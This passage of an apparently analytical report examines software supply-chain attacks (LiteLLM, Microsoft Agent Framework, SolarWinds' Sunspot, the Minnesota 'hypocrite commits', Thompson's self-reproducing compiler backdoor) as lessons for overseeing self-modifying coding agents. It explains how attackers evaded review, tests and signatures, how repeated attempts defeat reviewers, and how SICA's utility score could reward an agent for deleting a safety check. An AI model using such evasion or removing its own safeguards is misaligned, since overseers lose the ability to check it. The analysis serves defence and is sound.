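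On 10 October someone used that key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token. The agents needed a token to open pull requests, but this one belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation and carried all of the owner's rights. The intruder used it to run jobs in the company's CI that collected more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights.

The attacker then tried to make the release system fetch its package from a malicious repository. The review rule blocked this change because the attacker could not get the required approval. But the owner's token also gave the attacker permission to switch the rule off, so the attacker did so and pushed the change.

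The attacker still needed approval for the release. Normally an authorised engineer starts a LiteLLM release, and a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office approves it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to get fixes out faster, so that any engineer could approve a release that another had started. The new rule required two accounts, which would normally belong to two people, but the attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

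Restoring the stricter rule might not have been enough, since anyone with an owner's token could have changed it again. Wang believes the attacker used separate identities to avoid leaving conspicuous entries in the audit logs, where approvals that look normal draw less attention than a disabled control.

The malicious version reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. The company learned of it shortly before 13:00 and had the release frozen by 13:23. Removing the Docker images took until 14:20, partly because the company had to wake the people with access. Wang does not say who raised the alarm. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models the accounts could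 use. No affected organisation has publicly confirmed a breach. Australian police have charged two alleged members of TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack, but nobody has identified the October attacker.

The owner's token is the most instructive part of this case for anyone who runs an agent that proposes code. The company's agents needed only to suggest changes, but the company had given them the power to rewrite every repository. The agents did not misbehave, but an outsider who broke into their platform gained the same power.

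### Microsoft Agent Framework in November 2026

Microsoft Agent Framework is an open-source toolkit for building AI agents. At 20:35 UTC on 17 November 2026 a malicious version of its main Python package appeared on PyPI, and another followed 33 minutes later. Both stole credentials, mainly for Microsoft's cloud and for build systems. The code ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if nobody used the framework.

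How the attacker got in is still unclear. On 25 November, Microsoft confirmed that someone had published the two versions without authorisation. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reports that the company also closed the GitHub repository as a precaution and gave no date for reopening it. Read's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (2026) found no matching release in the repository and no malicious code on its main branch. Genuine releases came in two file formats, alongside a companion package with the same version number, but the first malicious version came in only one format and had no companion. This suggests that the attacker built it elsewhere and uploaded it directly, as in LiteLLM's March case. Earlier in the year, an attacker had used a stolen PyPI token to attack another Microsoft package, but Read has not linked the two attacks.

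Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* puts the exposure at about 45 minutes, and Read reports that both versions were gone by about 21:30. The package gets roughly 41,000 downloads a week, so at the average rate about 200 downloads would have occurred in that time. Read also reports that the service receiving the stolen data captured at most 50 submissions. Any one of them could still contain working credentials for a company's build system.

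Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* says that the company detected both versions within three minutes of publication. Endor Labs sells such detection, but its claim is plausible because several companies scan new releases as they appear. The first malicious version still stayed up for about half an hour after the reported detection.

### How rare patient attacks are

Much of the malware on package registries involves no hijacking. PyPI says that most of its malware arrives as new packages, among the 700 to 800 projects that people create there each day. Malicious releases of established packages are unusual. Among the cases above, only event-stream involved a maintainer who chose to give the attacker authority, as the maintainer of XZ Utils later did. Both LiteLLM attacks used stolen credentials. These are famous cases rather than a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a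 rate, but they suggest that slowly earning a maintainer's trust is much rarer than stealing an account.

It is hard to calculate the percentage of attacks in which the attacker patiently built trust first. Mini Shai-Hulud could count as one attack or as more than 170, and counting by package would make patient attacks look extremely rare because a worm infects so many packages. Sources also categorize attacks differently. CNCF files event-stream under malicious maintainers, while a separate dataset entry, *event-stream*, gives the cause as social engineering. Neither label shows how long the attacker worked to gain trust, which differed greatly between event-stream and XZ Utils.

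Attacks that use stolen credentials can also be slow. The October intruder at LiteLLM used a key exposed in May and spent 11 days inside the company's systems before publishing.

Undetected cases almost certainly bias any count, and probably in one direction. Suppose a catalogue lists K_q quick attacks and K_p patient ones, and that people detect a fraction d_q of the quick attacks and d_p of the patient ones. The true share of patient attacks is then

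(K_p / d_p) / (K_p / d_p + K_q / d_q)

Suppose a catalogue of detected attacks lists 98 quick ones and 2 patient ones. If people catch 90% of quick attacks but only 20% of patient ones, there were actually about 109 quick attacks and 10 patient ones, which raises the patient share from 2% to about 8%. More than 98% of patient attacks would have to go undetected for them to be as common as quick ones.

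The detection rate for patient attacks is unknown but probably low. Event-stream was discovered through a strange warning and XZ Utils through a half-second delay, by people who had not set out to find an attack. An attacker who avoided those slips might have stayed hidden for much longer. Quick attacks are easier to find because they usually try to steal from as many machines as possible before someone stops them. Trend Micro thinks the March malware in LiteLLM would have gone unnoticed if the attackers had written better code. That is probably too pessimistic, since scanners seem to have found the Agent Framework releases quickly, but a quick attack on an obscure package could still be missed.

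The difference in speed affects which defences work. PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore releases newer than, for example, three days. This would have kept out the LiteLLM and Agent Framework releases, all of which PyPI withdrew within three hours, but not event-stream's bad dependency or the XZ backdoor, which were both available for weeks. Urgent security fixes also need an exemption from the cooldown, and an attacker could try to pass off a malicious release as an urgent fix.

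For an agent that installs or updates its own dependencies, stolen credentials are therefore the more common danger, and cooldowns, pinned versions and narrowly limited tokens are easy ways to reduce it. Patient human attackers are rare, but that is much less reassuring about what the agent itself might propose, because a company that lets an agent edit its own code gives it, on the first day, the kind of trusted position that Jia Tan had to earn.

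## SolarWinds, 2019 to 2020: clean source and a compromised build

Unlike the attackers who bypassed LiteLLM's release process to upload malicious versions in March 2026, the intruders at SolarWinds, a Texas company that sells network management software, used the company's own release process. SolarWinds' build server compiled their backdoor into Orion, a suite that large companies and US government agencies use to monitor their networks, and SolarWinds then signed the result as usual. Updates released between March and June 2020 contained the backdoor, and nobody identified it until December. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*, a post by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, names Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service as the attacker.

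SolarWinds never established how the intruders got in, and it revised its estimate of when they did. In January 2021, its *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019 (September 4, according to Krebs on Security, 2021). In May 2021, *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, also from SolarWinds, reported that the intruders had been inside for at least nine months before October 2019, or since about January. They had read employees' email and moved files that the company believes held Orion's source code. GAO's post still gives the September date, but the May finding is a better measure of how long the intruders prepared.

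### A source file swapped during the build

The intruders installed a program on the build server that inserted a backdoor into the server's copy of the source code. Investigators call the program Sunspot and the backdoor Sunburst. According to *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security company that SolarWinds hired, the program watched for Orion builds, replaced one source file with a version that contained the backdoor, and restored the original when the build finished. Anyone who opened the file before or after the build would have seen the genuine code.

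A failed build would have prompted SolarWinds' developers to investigate, so Sunspot included several safeguards against causing one. For example, it replaced the file only if the original exactly matched the version the intruders expected. A routine edit to that file would have interrupted the attack, at least until they prepared a new replacement.

Before investigators found Sunspot, the security company ReversingLabs had only the finished files to examine. It noticed that SolarWinds had signed the first backdoored file within a minute of compiling it. That left too little time to swap the file, so ReversingLabs concluded that the attackers had changed the source, but it could not tell whether they had done so in the repository or only on the build machine. SolarWinds later confirmed that the attackers had not modified the repository.

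At the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021), Kevin Mandia, then chief executive of the security company FireEye, said that altering the build process made the attack portable to other companies. SolarWinds' chief executive agreed that its build process was common across the industry. He had an interest in saying so, but Sunspot did not rely on any unusual feature of Orion. Similarly, if a self-modifying agent could run programs on the machine that builds its next version, its reviewers could read and approve every self-edit while the machine produced something different from what they approved.

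### The trial in October 2019

Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack* reported evidence that the intruders were adding empty classes to Orion as early as October 2019. A class is a named container for code, and an empty one has no effect when the program runs. ReversingLabs found one in an Orion file dated 10 October 2019. This empty class had the same name as the class that later held the backdoor.

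Mandia called this a dry run to check that inserted code reached the production version of Orion. If it did, the intruders would know that their substitution had survived compilation and that SolarWinds had signed the result and shipped it to customers without anyone objecting. TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019* says the test injections continued through November.

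Sunspot's build date is 20 February 2020, the day SolarWinds says insertion of the backdoor began. The first known Orion file containing the backdoor dates from 24 March, about five and a half months after the trial.

This is a documented case of staging, in which an attacker first makes a harmless change to show that the route works. The evidence is better than for most of the preparatory changes in XZ Utils, which had plausible innocent explanations. SolarWinds' developers had not written the empty class, so it was not something an honest developer had left in the program. In January 2021 SolarWinds wrote that the October release "appears" to have contained test modifications, but by May it stated outright that the intruders had carried out a test run. The reuse of the name supports that conclusion.

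The trial was also the defenders' best opportunity to detect the compromise. The inserted class was empty, so a scanner for harmful behaviour would have had nothing to flag. Comparing the finished file with the source in the repository could have revealed the extra class months before any customer received the backdoor. This comparison detects harmless insertions as well as harmful ones, but SolarWinds introduced it only after the attack.

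### Why review, tests and signatures did not catch it

Source reviewers read changes in the repository, and the attackers made none there. Even seeing the altered file might not have helped them much. David A. Wheeler's *Preventing Supply Chain Attacks like SolarWinds* (Linux Foundation, 2021) points out that the attackers made their code look like what developers expected. ReversingLabs found that the attackers had copied the naming style of real Orion functions, which would also have helped hide the code from anyone inspecting the finished product.

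The tests ran on the compromised product, but the attackers designed the backdoor to stay inactive during them. It did not interfere with Orion's normal functions, and it stayed dormant for up to two weeks after installation, according to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). Microsoft found that it also shut itself down on machines that appeared to belong to a test network or to SolarWinds. Automated tests usually run soon after a build and on the developer's own machines, so they would have shown Orion working correctly. The code hidden in event-stream's dependency had similarly done nothing outside the application it targeted.

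SolarWinds signed Orion's files after compiling them, so the signature covered the backdoor too. The signature was valid and correctly showed that the files came from SolarWinds. Wheeler notes that two standard pieces of security advice, to install only signed software and to keep it up to date, gave customers no protection. The backdoor reached the customers who updated promptly.

Other kinds of checks might have caught the attack. CrowdStrike's *Stellar Performances* reports that a malware scanner the company had released in September 2019 flagged Sunspot with high confidence when CrowdStrike researchers tested it afterwards. SolarWinds did not use CrowdStrike's software at the time. ReversingLabs argues that comparing the behaviour of successive Orion versions would have raised alarms, because a library file suddenly gained the ability to inspect other running programs and restart the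 computer. Both companies sell such tools and made these claims when they already knew what to look for. Neither result shows how many false alarms a team would have had to investigate before finding the real one.

### Thousands of downloads and fewer than 100 victims

CISA's *Joint Statement* (January 2021), issued with the FBI and US intelligence agencies, reported that about 18,000 Orion customers were affected. A "much smaller number" had suffered further attacks on their systems, and investigators had so far identified fewer than ten US government agencies among them.

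SolarWinds objects to describing all 18,000 customers as hacked, because the figure comes from download records. Some customers never installed the update, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact its operators. From a sample of network records, SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 customers through the backdoor. Mandia told the Senate that Microsoft had counted about 60 victims and the government about 100. These estimates are reasonably consistent but may not cover quite the same group, since the committee's chairman said some victims of the wider campaign did not use SolarWinds' products.

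The attackers were probably selective because they were spies with particular targets. Selectivity also helped them stay hidden. Suppose each organisation they attack has a probability *p* of tracing the intrusion back to Orion, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* victims does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each victim has a one in a thousand chance of discovering the compromise, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with 100 victims, and discovery is almost certain with 18,000. But victims differ greatly in skill, and a company like FireEye was far more likely than most to find the cause.

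In June 2020 the attackers removed the backdoor from SolarWinds' environment, so SolarWinds stopped producing new copies that someone might examine. The copies already on customers' machines remained, and the attackers could keep using them.

### What FireEye noticed

At least two customers had reported suspicious activity to SolarWinds before FireEye did. SolarWinds investigated the first report with the customer and two outside security companies, and the second in November 2020, but did not find the backdoor either time. Wired's *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever* describes what may be one of these cases. According to its sources, investigators at the US Justice Department suspected a flaw in Orion and referred SolarWinds to a specific file, but the company's engineers could not find a vulnerability in their code. They may have searched the stored source, which did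 not contain the backdoor.

FireEye's investigation began with a login alert in late November 2020. A second phone had been registered to an employee's account to receive the codes needed to enter the company's network. Mandia (2021) says in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia* that such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye followed this one up and learned that the employee had not registered the phone and that someone else was using the account.

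About 100 people worked on the investigation. On 8 December FireEye announced that a state-sponsored attacker had broken in, although it did not yet know how. The earliest trace of the intruders was on a server that ran Orion, and when every other lead had run out, the team took the software apart. Mandia told the senators that this was "the last place you'd look for an intrusion". The update contained 18,000 files, 3,500 of them executable, and the analysts had over a million lines of machine instructions to work through.

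FireEye told SolarWinds about the backdoor on 12 December and published its findings the next day. It then worked with Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy to activate a built-in feature that stopped the backdoor from running. This did not remove the attackers from networks where they had already found another way in.

The attackers gave themselves away by what they did after the backdoor let them in. Had they left FireEye alone, or had its staff dismissed the alert as another employee's new phone, the backdoor might have stayed hidden much longer. Finding it also took more skilled labour than most of Orion's other customers could have supplied.

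### Builds that check one another

By May 2021, SolarWinds was building its software in three separate environments with separate user credentials and comparing the results. In June 2022, it announced a more complete redesign, the Next-Generation Build System. Its build machines are destroyed after a single task, so an intruder has no permanent server on which to leave a program like Sunspot.

SolarWinds' *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* describes a different role for each of the three environments. The standard environment builds the product and stores a signed record of each step, a form of provenance. It also sends the same build jobs to a validation environment, which has no internet connection and which only a few employees can access. The security environment scans the product before release. A SolarWinds information sheet compares this arrangement with Executive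 Order 14028, under which the US government asks its software suppliers to use "administratively separate build environments".

Comparing builds is useful only if two untampered builds of the same source produce the same file. Compilers often record details such as the build time, so their outputs can differ even when nothing is wrong. SolarWinds therefore changed how it compiles all its products to make the builds reproducible.

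If this system had been in place in October 2019, Sunspot would have altered the file from one environment but not the other, and the mismatch would have exposed the empty class. To avoid detection, the intruders would have had to make the same change in both environments, one of which they could not reach over the internet. That would have been much harder, though perhaps not impossible for people who had spent at least nine months studying the company.

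Comparing builds cannot detect a harmful change in the repository, because every environment will compile that change into its build. It also would not detect a harmful self-edit that an agent's reviewers had approved.

SolarWinds also runs all three environments itself, and Orion's source is closed, so customers cannot repeat the builds. Wheeler had criticised SolarWinds' security practices, including publicly exposed passwords, but doubted that better server protection would necessarily have stopped the attack. He had called for independent organisations to rebuild software from its source and check that the results match, the one strong countermeasure he knew of. For closed products like Orion, he suggested giving the source to a few trusted outside rebuilders.

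## The Linux kernel patch experiment and what reviewers catch

Comparing builds cannot catch a harmful change in the source code, so reviewers have to catch it before it is merged. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether reviewers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, would do so. They submitted small patches that seemed to fix minor bugs but that they believed would introduce more serious ones. They called them "hypocrite commits" and did not tell the reviewers about the experiment.

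### Five patches under two false names

Kernel developers email patches to public lists, where the maintainer of the relevant part of the kernel reviews them. Wu and Lu used Gmail accounts under the names James Bond and George Acosta, although the kernel's rules do not allow false identities.

Wu and Lu's *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* describes three flawed patches of fewer than five lines each. Wu and Lu write that whenever a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they immediately pointed out the bug, asked the maintainer not to apply the patch and sent a correct version. Their 2020 FAQ, *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, repeats that maintainers agreed in all three cases not to go ahead and that none of the patches became a commit. This account implies that reviewers approved every flawed patch they saw.

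The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers, reviewed the emails and reached a different conclusion in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021), which covers five patches.

| Sent in 2020 | Name used | The patch | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | James Bond | An incomplete but sincere fix, which the researchers say went out under the false name by accident | The maintainer ignored it because kernel developers had by then recognised the name as false |
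| 9 August | James Bond | Invalid, and a copy of an earlier bad patch | Maintainers rejected it; the first reply came after seven hours |
| 20 August | George Acosta | Valid, although the researchers meant it to contain a bug | The maintainer accepted it |
| 20 August | George Acosta | Incorrect | A reviewer quickly saw that it was wrong and suggested corrections |
| 21 August | James Bond | Incorrect | The maintainer saw that it was wrong and suggested corrections; the first reply came after six days |

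According to this account, reviewers approved none of the three flawed patches. The one study patch they approved was harmless, because the researchers had misunderstood how that part of the kernel worked. The researchers asked about it after the maintainer had accepted it and learned that it was fine. The board could not explain why the paper still presented it as flawed.

The accepted patch also shows how weak the experiment's safeguards were. Wu and Lu had promised that no patch they believed to be flawed would become a commit, but this one did. It was harmless only because they had failed to write the bug they intended. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) acknowledges that one of the four study patches was valid, but says that none of the four passed review. That cannot be right, because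 the valid patch was accepted.

The board concluded that "our patch-review processes worked as intended". The programme committee of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had accepted the paper, agreed that no buggy patch had entered the kernel, but said developers had turned the three down "for various reasons, not necessarily related to the bugs themselves" (IEEE S&P, 2021). The committee also called the paper's description of the patches ambiguous and in places misleading, and did not think the experiments supported the paper's main claims.

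The board's members help run the process it was judging, so its verdict deserves some caution. Still, in two of the three cases a reviewer told the submitter how to correct the patch, so the reviewer had probably noticed that something was wrong. But a reviewer can see that a patch is a bad fix without seeing its security flaw. Rejecting the patch for either reason protects the kernel equally well, but only a rejection because of the security flaw would show that reviewers can detect hidden flaws.

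Three patches is also a very small sample. If reviewers catch each flawed patch with probability *c*, independently of the others, they catch all three with probability *c*³. Reviewers who caught only half of such patches would still catch all three one time in eight.

### The catch rate for past kernel bugs

The paper also contains a larger body of evidence, which does not depend on the experiment. Wu and Lu collected kernel patches from January 2015 to August 2020 that contained a use-after-free bug, in which a program goes on using memory it has already released. They defined the catch rate as

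catch rate = N_C / (N_C + N_E)

where N_C is the number of these bugs that maintainers caught in review and N_E is the number that got into the kernel and came to light later. The rate was 56.6% for their baseline group. It fell to 19.4% for bugs that depended on the timing of operations running at once, the hardest category they measured.

The true rate could be higher or lower than these figures. Wu and Lu call them upper bounds because N_E omits merged bugs that are still undiscovered. But N_C is probably incomplete too, since a maintainer may reject a patch for its style, or ask for a rewrite, and never mention the memory bug that this keeps out of the kernel.

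The figures are at least compatible with the board's account. At a catch rate of 56.6%, reviewers would stop all three flawed patches about 18% of the time. At 19.4%, they would do so less than 1% of the time, so the kernel's reviewers were either lucky or facing easier bugs than those behind the 19.4% figure.

### The ban and the withdrawal

Four reviewers read the paper for the IEEE S&P conference, and their scores put it in the top 5% of submissions. One briefly raised a possible ethical problem, but nobody followed it up. When Wu and Lu posted the abstract on Twitter in November 2020, other researchers objected that they had experimented on people without consent. Wu and Lu asked their university's ethics board about the study only after these objections. The board decided that it was not research on human subjects, and the conference kept the paper. IEEE S&P later found that Wu and Lu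 had given the board too little detail, and regretted letting them seek the board's opinion after the experiment was over.

The ban came several months later, after a different set of patches. On 6 April 2021, a University of Minnesota researcher sent the kernel a handful of poor-quality fixes, and many developers assumed the experiment had resumed. On 20 April, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable releases, called for maintainers to reject everything from the university, and on 21 April he proposed undoing its earlier contributions. The university suspended the research that day, according to its *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021).

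Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper in a letter of 26 April. Their stated reasons were that they had wasted the kernel community's effort without its knowledge or permission and that they did not want other researchers to copy their methods, not that the findings were wrong.

Suspicion of the April patches was mistaken. The University of Minnesota explained that they came from a separate project and that the researchers had sent them in good faith, although it agreed that they were unnecessary and of poor quality. On 29 April, Kroah-Hartman was still describing the university's commits in general as bad-faith submissions. When someone complained about this on the kernel mailing list, Cook (2021), a member of the advisory board, agreed that the message should have distinguished deliberate flaws from honest mistakes.

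Kernel developers misjudged contributors' intent in both directions within a year. In August 2020, one developer patiently taught an apparent beginner who had knowingly submitted a bad patch. In April 2021, developers mistook sloppy but sincere work for an attack.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, the board recommended that the university find an experienced developer to vet its patches before submission, and warned that the patches would otherwise "continue to find a chilly reception". The board did not ask for a permanent ban.

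### What the audit of 435 commits found

Kernel developers re-reviewed 435 commits linked to the university because nobody knew at first which contributions were deliberate sabotage. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) noted that the board thanked 85 people for this work.

They judged 349 of the commits correct. Another 39 needed fixing or removing, and other developers had already repaired or reverted 25 more. Of the remaining 22, 12 affected code that the kernel no longer contained, nine dated from before the research group existed, and one was a faulty commit whose author had asked for its removal. The 39 apparently include the valid George Acosta patch, which the board removed because of the false name. That leaves 64 faulty commits, about 15% of the total, and nobody seems to have noticed 38 of them before the audit.

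The university says all of this was honest work, apart from the George Acosta patch. So review stopped three deliberately flawed patches but had let through more than 60 accidental mistakes from the same university. These results are consistent, because the researchers contributed hundreds of patches over several years and tried to plant a bug in only four. But the accidental mistakes make it hard to accept that review in general "worked as intended".

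The 15% is the share of merged commits that were wrong. The share of faulty patches that maintainers missed is unknown, because it depends on how many they rejected. The university's contributors may also have been worse than average. Gunthorpe (2021), a kernel maintainer, called the results "as expected" from people who rely on static analysers, programs that search code for bugs without running it. He wrote that such people often lack detailed knowledge of the kernel and can rarely test their fixes.

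### Experiments in which the flaws are known

An experiment can avoid the problem of unknown bugs by giving reviewers code whose flaws the researchers already know. *Less is More* (2022) did this with 150 participants. The change they reviewed contained two vulnerabilities: an error message that revealed sensitive information and a weak cryptographic algorithm. Ninety-two participants (61%) found at least one.

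Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One received no instructions about security, one was told to look for security problems, and two received a security checklist, which for one of them was tailored to the change under review. The instruction helped, but to the researchers' surprise, the checklists brought no further improvement, even though a tailored list should have pointed people towards the flaws.

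Since three of the four groups were prompted in some way, 61% is probably higher than the detection rate when nobody mentions security. The result also helps explain why so few review comments concern security. Many reviewers can recognise a vulnerability but are not looking for one. A project can improve detection with almost no effort by asking reviewers to look for vulnerabilities.

Telling reviewers to think about security can only help with flaws they can recognise. Both vulnerabilities in the experiment were of well-known types, but many of the kernel bugs that Wu and Lu studied depended on how a few new lines interacted with code elsewhere. A reviewer given that instruction would still have needed to know the other code.

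Adding reviewers takes more work, and experts disagree about how much review is worth. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites Edmundson and colleagues, who thought manual review could be impractical because it takes several people to find a vulnerability. It also cites OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance, which calls secure code review probably the most effective way to find security bugs early. Both could be right, since even the most effective method available can take a lot of work and miss many bugs.

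If each reviewer has a 61% chance of noticing a problem and reviewers err independently, two reviewers will both miss it about 15% of the time, and three will all miss it about 6% of the time. In practice, people with similar training tend to overlook the same things. A second reviewer therefore protects well against a colleague's tiredness or carelessness, but much less well against a flaw that is hard for everyone to see.

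*Less is More* used a single code change, so it does not show how detection varies with the size of a change or the reviewer's workload. The kernel offers some indirect evidence on size. Of the recorded kernel vulnerabilities that Wu and Lu could trace to a particular commit, 138 (9.8%) came from patches of under 30 lines meant to fix minor issues. Larger or more ambitious changes caused most of the rest. That is a reason to split big changes into smaller ones, but the small ones still need careful review.

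Workload probably matters too, though its effect is harder to isolate. According to Wu and Lu, the Linux community receives over 400 bug reports a day by email, and two of their own patches waited about a week for a first reply. The advisory board described reviewers' and maintainers' time as the scarcest resource. XZ Utils had even less of it, since one tired volunteer reviewed almost everything. But a reply may also be slow because the reviewer was careful, so waiting times are weak evidence of how many flaws get through.

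### AI reviewers

Some projects now use AI reviewers, which do not get tired, alongside human ones. Qodo's *Already Fixed Too Late* (2026) examined bugs introduced in one pull request and fixed in a later one. Several of the projects already used AI review tools, and the bugs had passed both human and automated review.

The study counted only bugs that got through review and were merged, so it shows that AI reviewers miss real bugs but not what share they catch. It also did not measure how serious the bugs were or whether any were malicious. Qodo used a code review engine that it sells for the analysis, and checked the engine's output on a sample from each project.

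Qodo blames the misses on reviewing a change without the context of the full codebase. That is plausible and fits what happened with the kernel bugs. But the study did not compare reviewers with and without that context, so it cannot show that supplying it would solve the problem.

In the study by Bai and colleagues, a language model missed some of the insecure patches. The study came closer to testing security review, but the agents that wrote those patches were not trying to hide anything.

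A catch rate means little without a false alarm rate, because harmful changes are rare. Suppose one change in 1,000 is harmful, and an AI reviewer flags 90% of harmful changes and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 changes, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 4,995. Fewer than 2% of its warnings would be right, and people would soon learn to dismiss them. The audit of the Minnesota commits had a mild version of this problem, because developers had to clear about nine correct commits for every new mistake they found. They could justify that effort in an emergency, but could not sustain it for every change.

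A project can reduce false alarms by making the AI reviewer less sensitive, but the reviewer will then miss more real problems. The right balance depends on the change. Reading a great many false alarms may be worthwhile when an agent edits its own test suite, because those edits determine what later edits must pass, but it probably isn't when the agent corrects its documentation.

### Honest and dishonest authors

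An honest author wants the reviewer to find mistakes, and so answers questions truthfully, accepts corrections, and does not place errors where people are least likely to look. Even with this help, reviewers miss a lot. The kernel's 56.6% and the experiment's 61% measure different things, but neither supports relying on a single reviewer to stop a serious flaw. When the author is honest, missed mistakes are often tolerable because tests, users and later developers can still find them, as they did with 25 of the Minnesota commits.

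A dishonest author's patch can look just like an honest author's buggy one. In a comment on LWN's *An update on the UMN affair* (2021), a kernel developer who writes as viro asked for evidence that malicious patches have recognisable features that make them easier to catch than innocent buggy ones. The Minnesota episode provides no such evidence. After the maintainer pointed out the error in the patch of 21 August, "James Bond" admitted it and apologised, as an embarrassed beginner would have.

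The dishonest author can also choose what to attempt, and can try again. Wu and Lu observe that a malicious contributor whose patch fails can simply send a different one. If reviewers catch each attempt with probability *c*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts gets through is

1 − *c*ᵏ

If reviewers catch 56.6% of bad patches, the chance that at least one gets through is 82% after three attempts and 94% after five. These figures assume that reviewers learn nothing from the patches they catch. If they remember who sent them, the attempts are no longer independent, and a contributor may get only one or two before reviewers become suspicious.

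By 10 August some kernel developers knew that James Bond was a false name, so a maintainer ignored the sincere patch sent under it. But later that month a different maintainer reviewed another James Bond patch and suggested improvements. The warning had not reached all of the kernel's many maintainers.

The operator of a self-modifying agent can track rejected proposals more easily than kernel maintainers can, because they all come from one source. The operator can keep every rejected self-edit, with the reason for the rejection, and show that history to whoever reviews the next one. But the operator cannot easily treat a rejection as evidence of bad intent, because most rejected edits will be honest mistakes and a deliberately harmful one could look the same.

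## Thompson's compiler and its repetition with self-modifying coding agents

Reviewers who read a patch assume that the program people run will do what its source code says. That assumption failed at SolarWinds because Sunspot swapped a file during the build, but Sunspot was a separate program that investigators could find and remove. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson (1984) described a backdoor in the build tool itself that survives even when the tool is rebuilt from clean source. In September 2026, Roesner and Kohno reported experiments on whether something similar can happen to an agent that writes its own next version.

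### A compiler that restores its own backdoor

A compiler translates source code into a program that a machine can run. The C compiler was itself written in C, so developers build a new version by compiling its source code with the version they already have.

A compiler can contain information that is no longer in its source. C programmers write some special characters as short codes, such as `\n` for a new line. Suppose the developers want to add a code for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. They must first write the number in the compiler's source, because the existing compiler does not recognise the new code. Once they have built and installed the new compiler, they can replace the number with the code, and the source will still compile. The number 11 is no longer in the source, but each compiler builds it into the next.

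A backdoor can be passed on the same way. Thompson altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, the result also accepted a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed the change, so he added a second alteration, which recognised the compiler's own source and put both alterations into the new compiler. After compiling this version once and installing it, he could delete both alterations from the source and the backdoor would remain.

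Write C(s) for the program that a compiler C produces from source s, and let s be the clean source of the compiler. An honest compiler G and a compromised compiler B then satisfy

G(s) = G and B(s) = B

In Thompson's attack, an honest compiler and a backdoored one both reproduce themselves from the same clean source, so nobody can tell from reading the source which one they have. Rebuilding the compiler does not help if the backdoored one does the rebuilding.

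Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. He added that he could have used an assembler, a loader or processor microcode instead of a compiler, and that backdoors are harder to detect at lower levels. He is right that reading the source proves nothing about the installed compiler. But B and G are still different files, and a technique called diverse double-compiling can expose the difference by using a second, independent compiler.

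An agent that writes its successor is in a similar position to the C compiler, but the comparison is loose. The agent may behave differently from one run to the next, which a compiler normally does not. If the agent edits only its scaffold, it also passes on prompts and code that a person can read, whereas a compiled compiler is close to unreadable.

### How three research agents edit themselves

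Roesner and Kohno tested three published systems, all of which rewrite the scaffold and leave the model's weights alone.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) takes its name from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of an AI that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmark tests instead. The DGM starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. A model reads the parent's logs and proposes a new feature, which the parent adds to its own code. The new agent attempts 10 tasks, then more if it does well.

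The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored lower than their own parents. Over 80 rounds, the best score on that benchmark rose from 20% to 50%.

The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) can edit more of itself. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, let it change its whole codebase, including its prompts, its tools and the mechanisms that oversee it. SICA ranks its versions by a utility that combines the benchmark score *p*, the cost *c* in dollars and the time *t* in seconds for each problem:

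U = 0.5*p* + 0.25(1 − min(1, *c*/10)) + 0.25(1 − min(1, *t*/300))

SICA halves an agent's utility if the agent runs out of time. The best version so far then writes the next one. In a run of 15 rounds that cost about $7,000, SICA's success rate on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to 53%.

This formula doesn't measure security, so it can reward an agent for removing a safeguard. If a safety check takes 30 seconds per problem, deleting it raises U by 0.025, as much as raising the benchmark score by five percentage points. Robeyns and colleagues suggest adding safety tests to the benchmark, which would give such a safeguard some value in the score.

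SICA also has an overseer, a language model that checks every 30 seconds whether the agent is stuck or has strayed from its task, and can stop the agent. According to Roesner and Kohno, a committee of three differently prompted models reviews each proposed change before SICA makes it.

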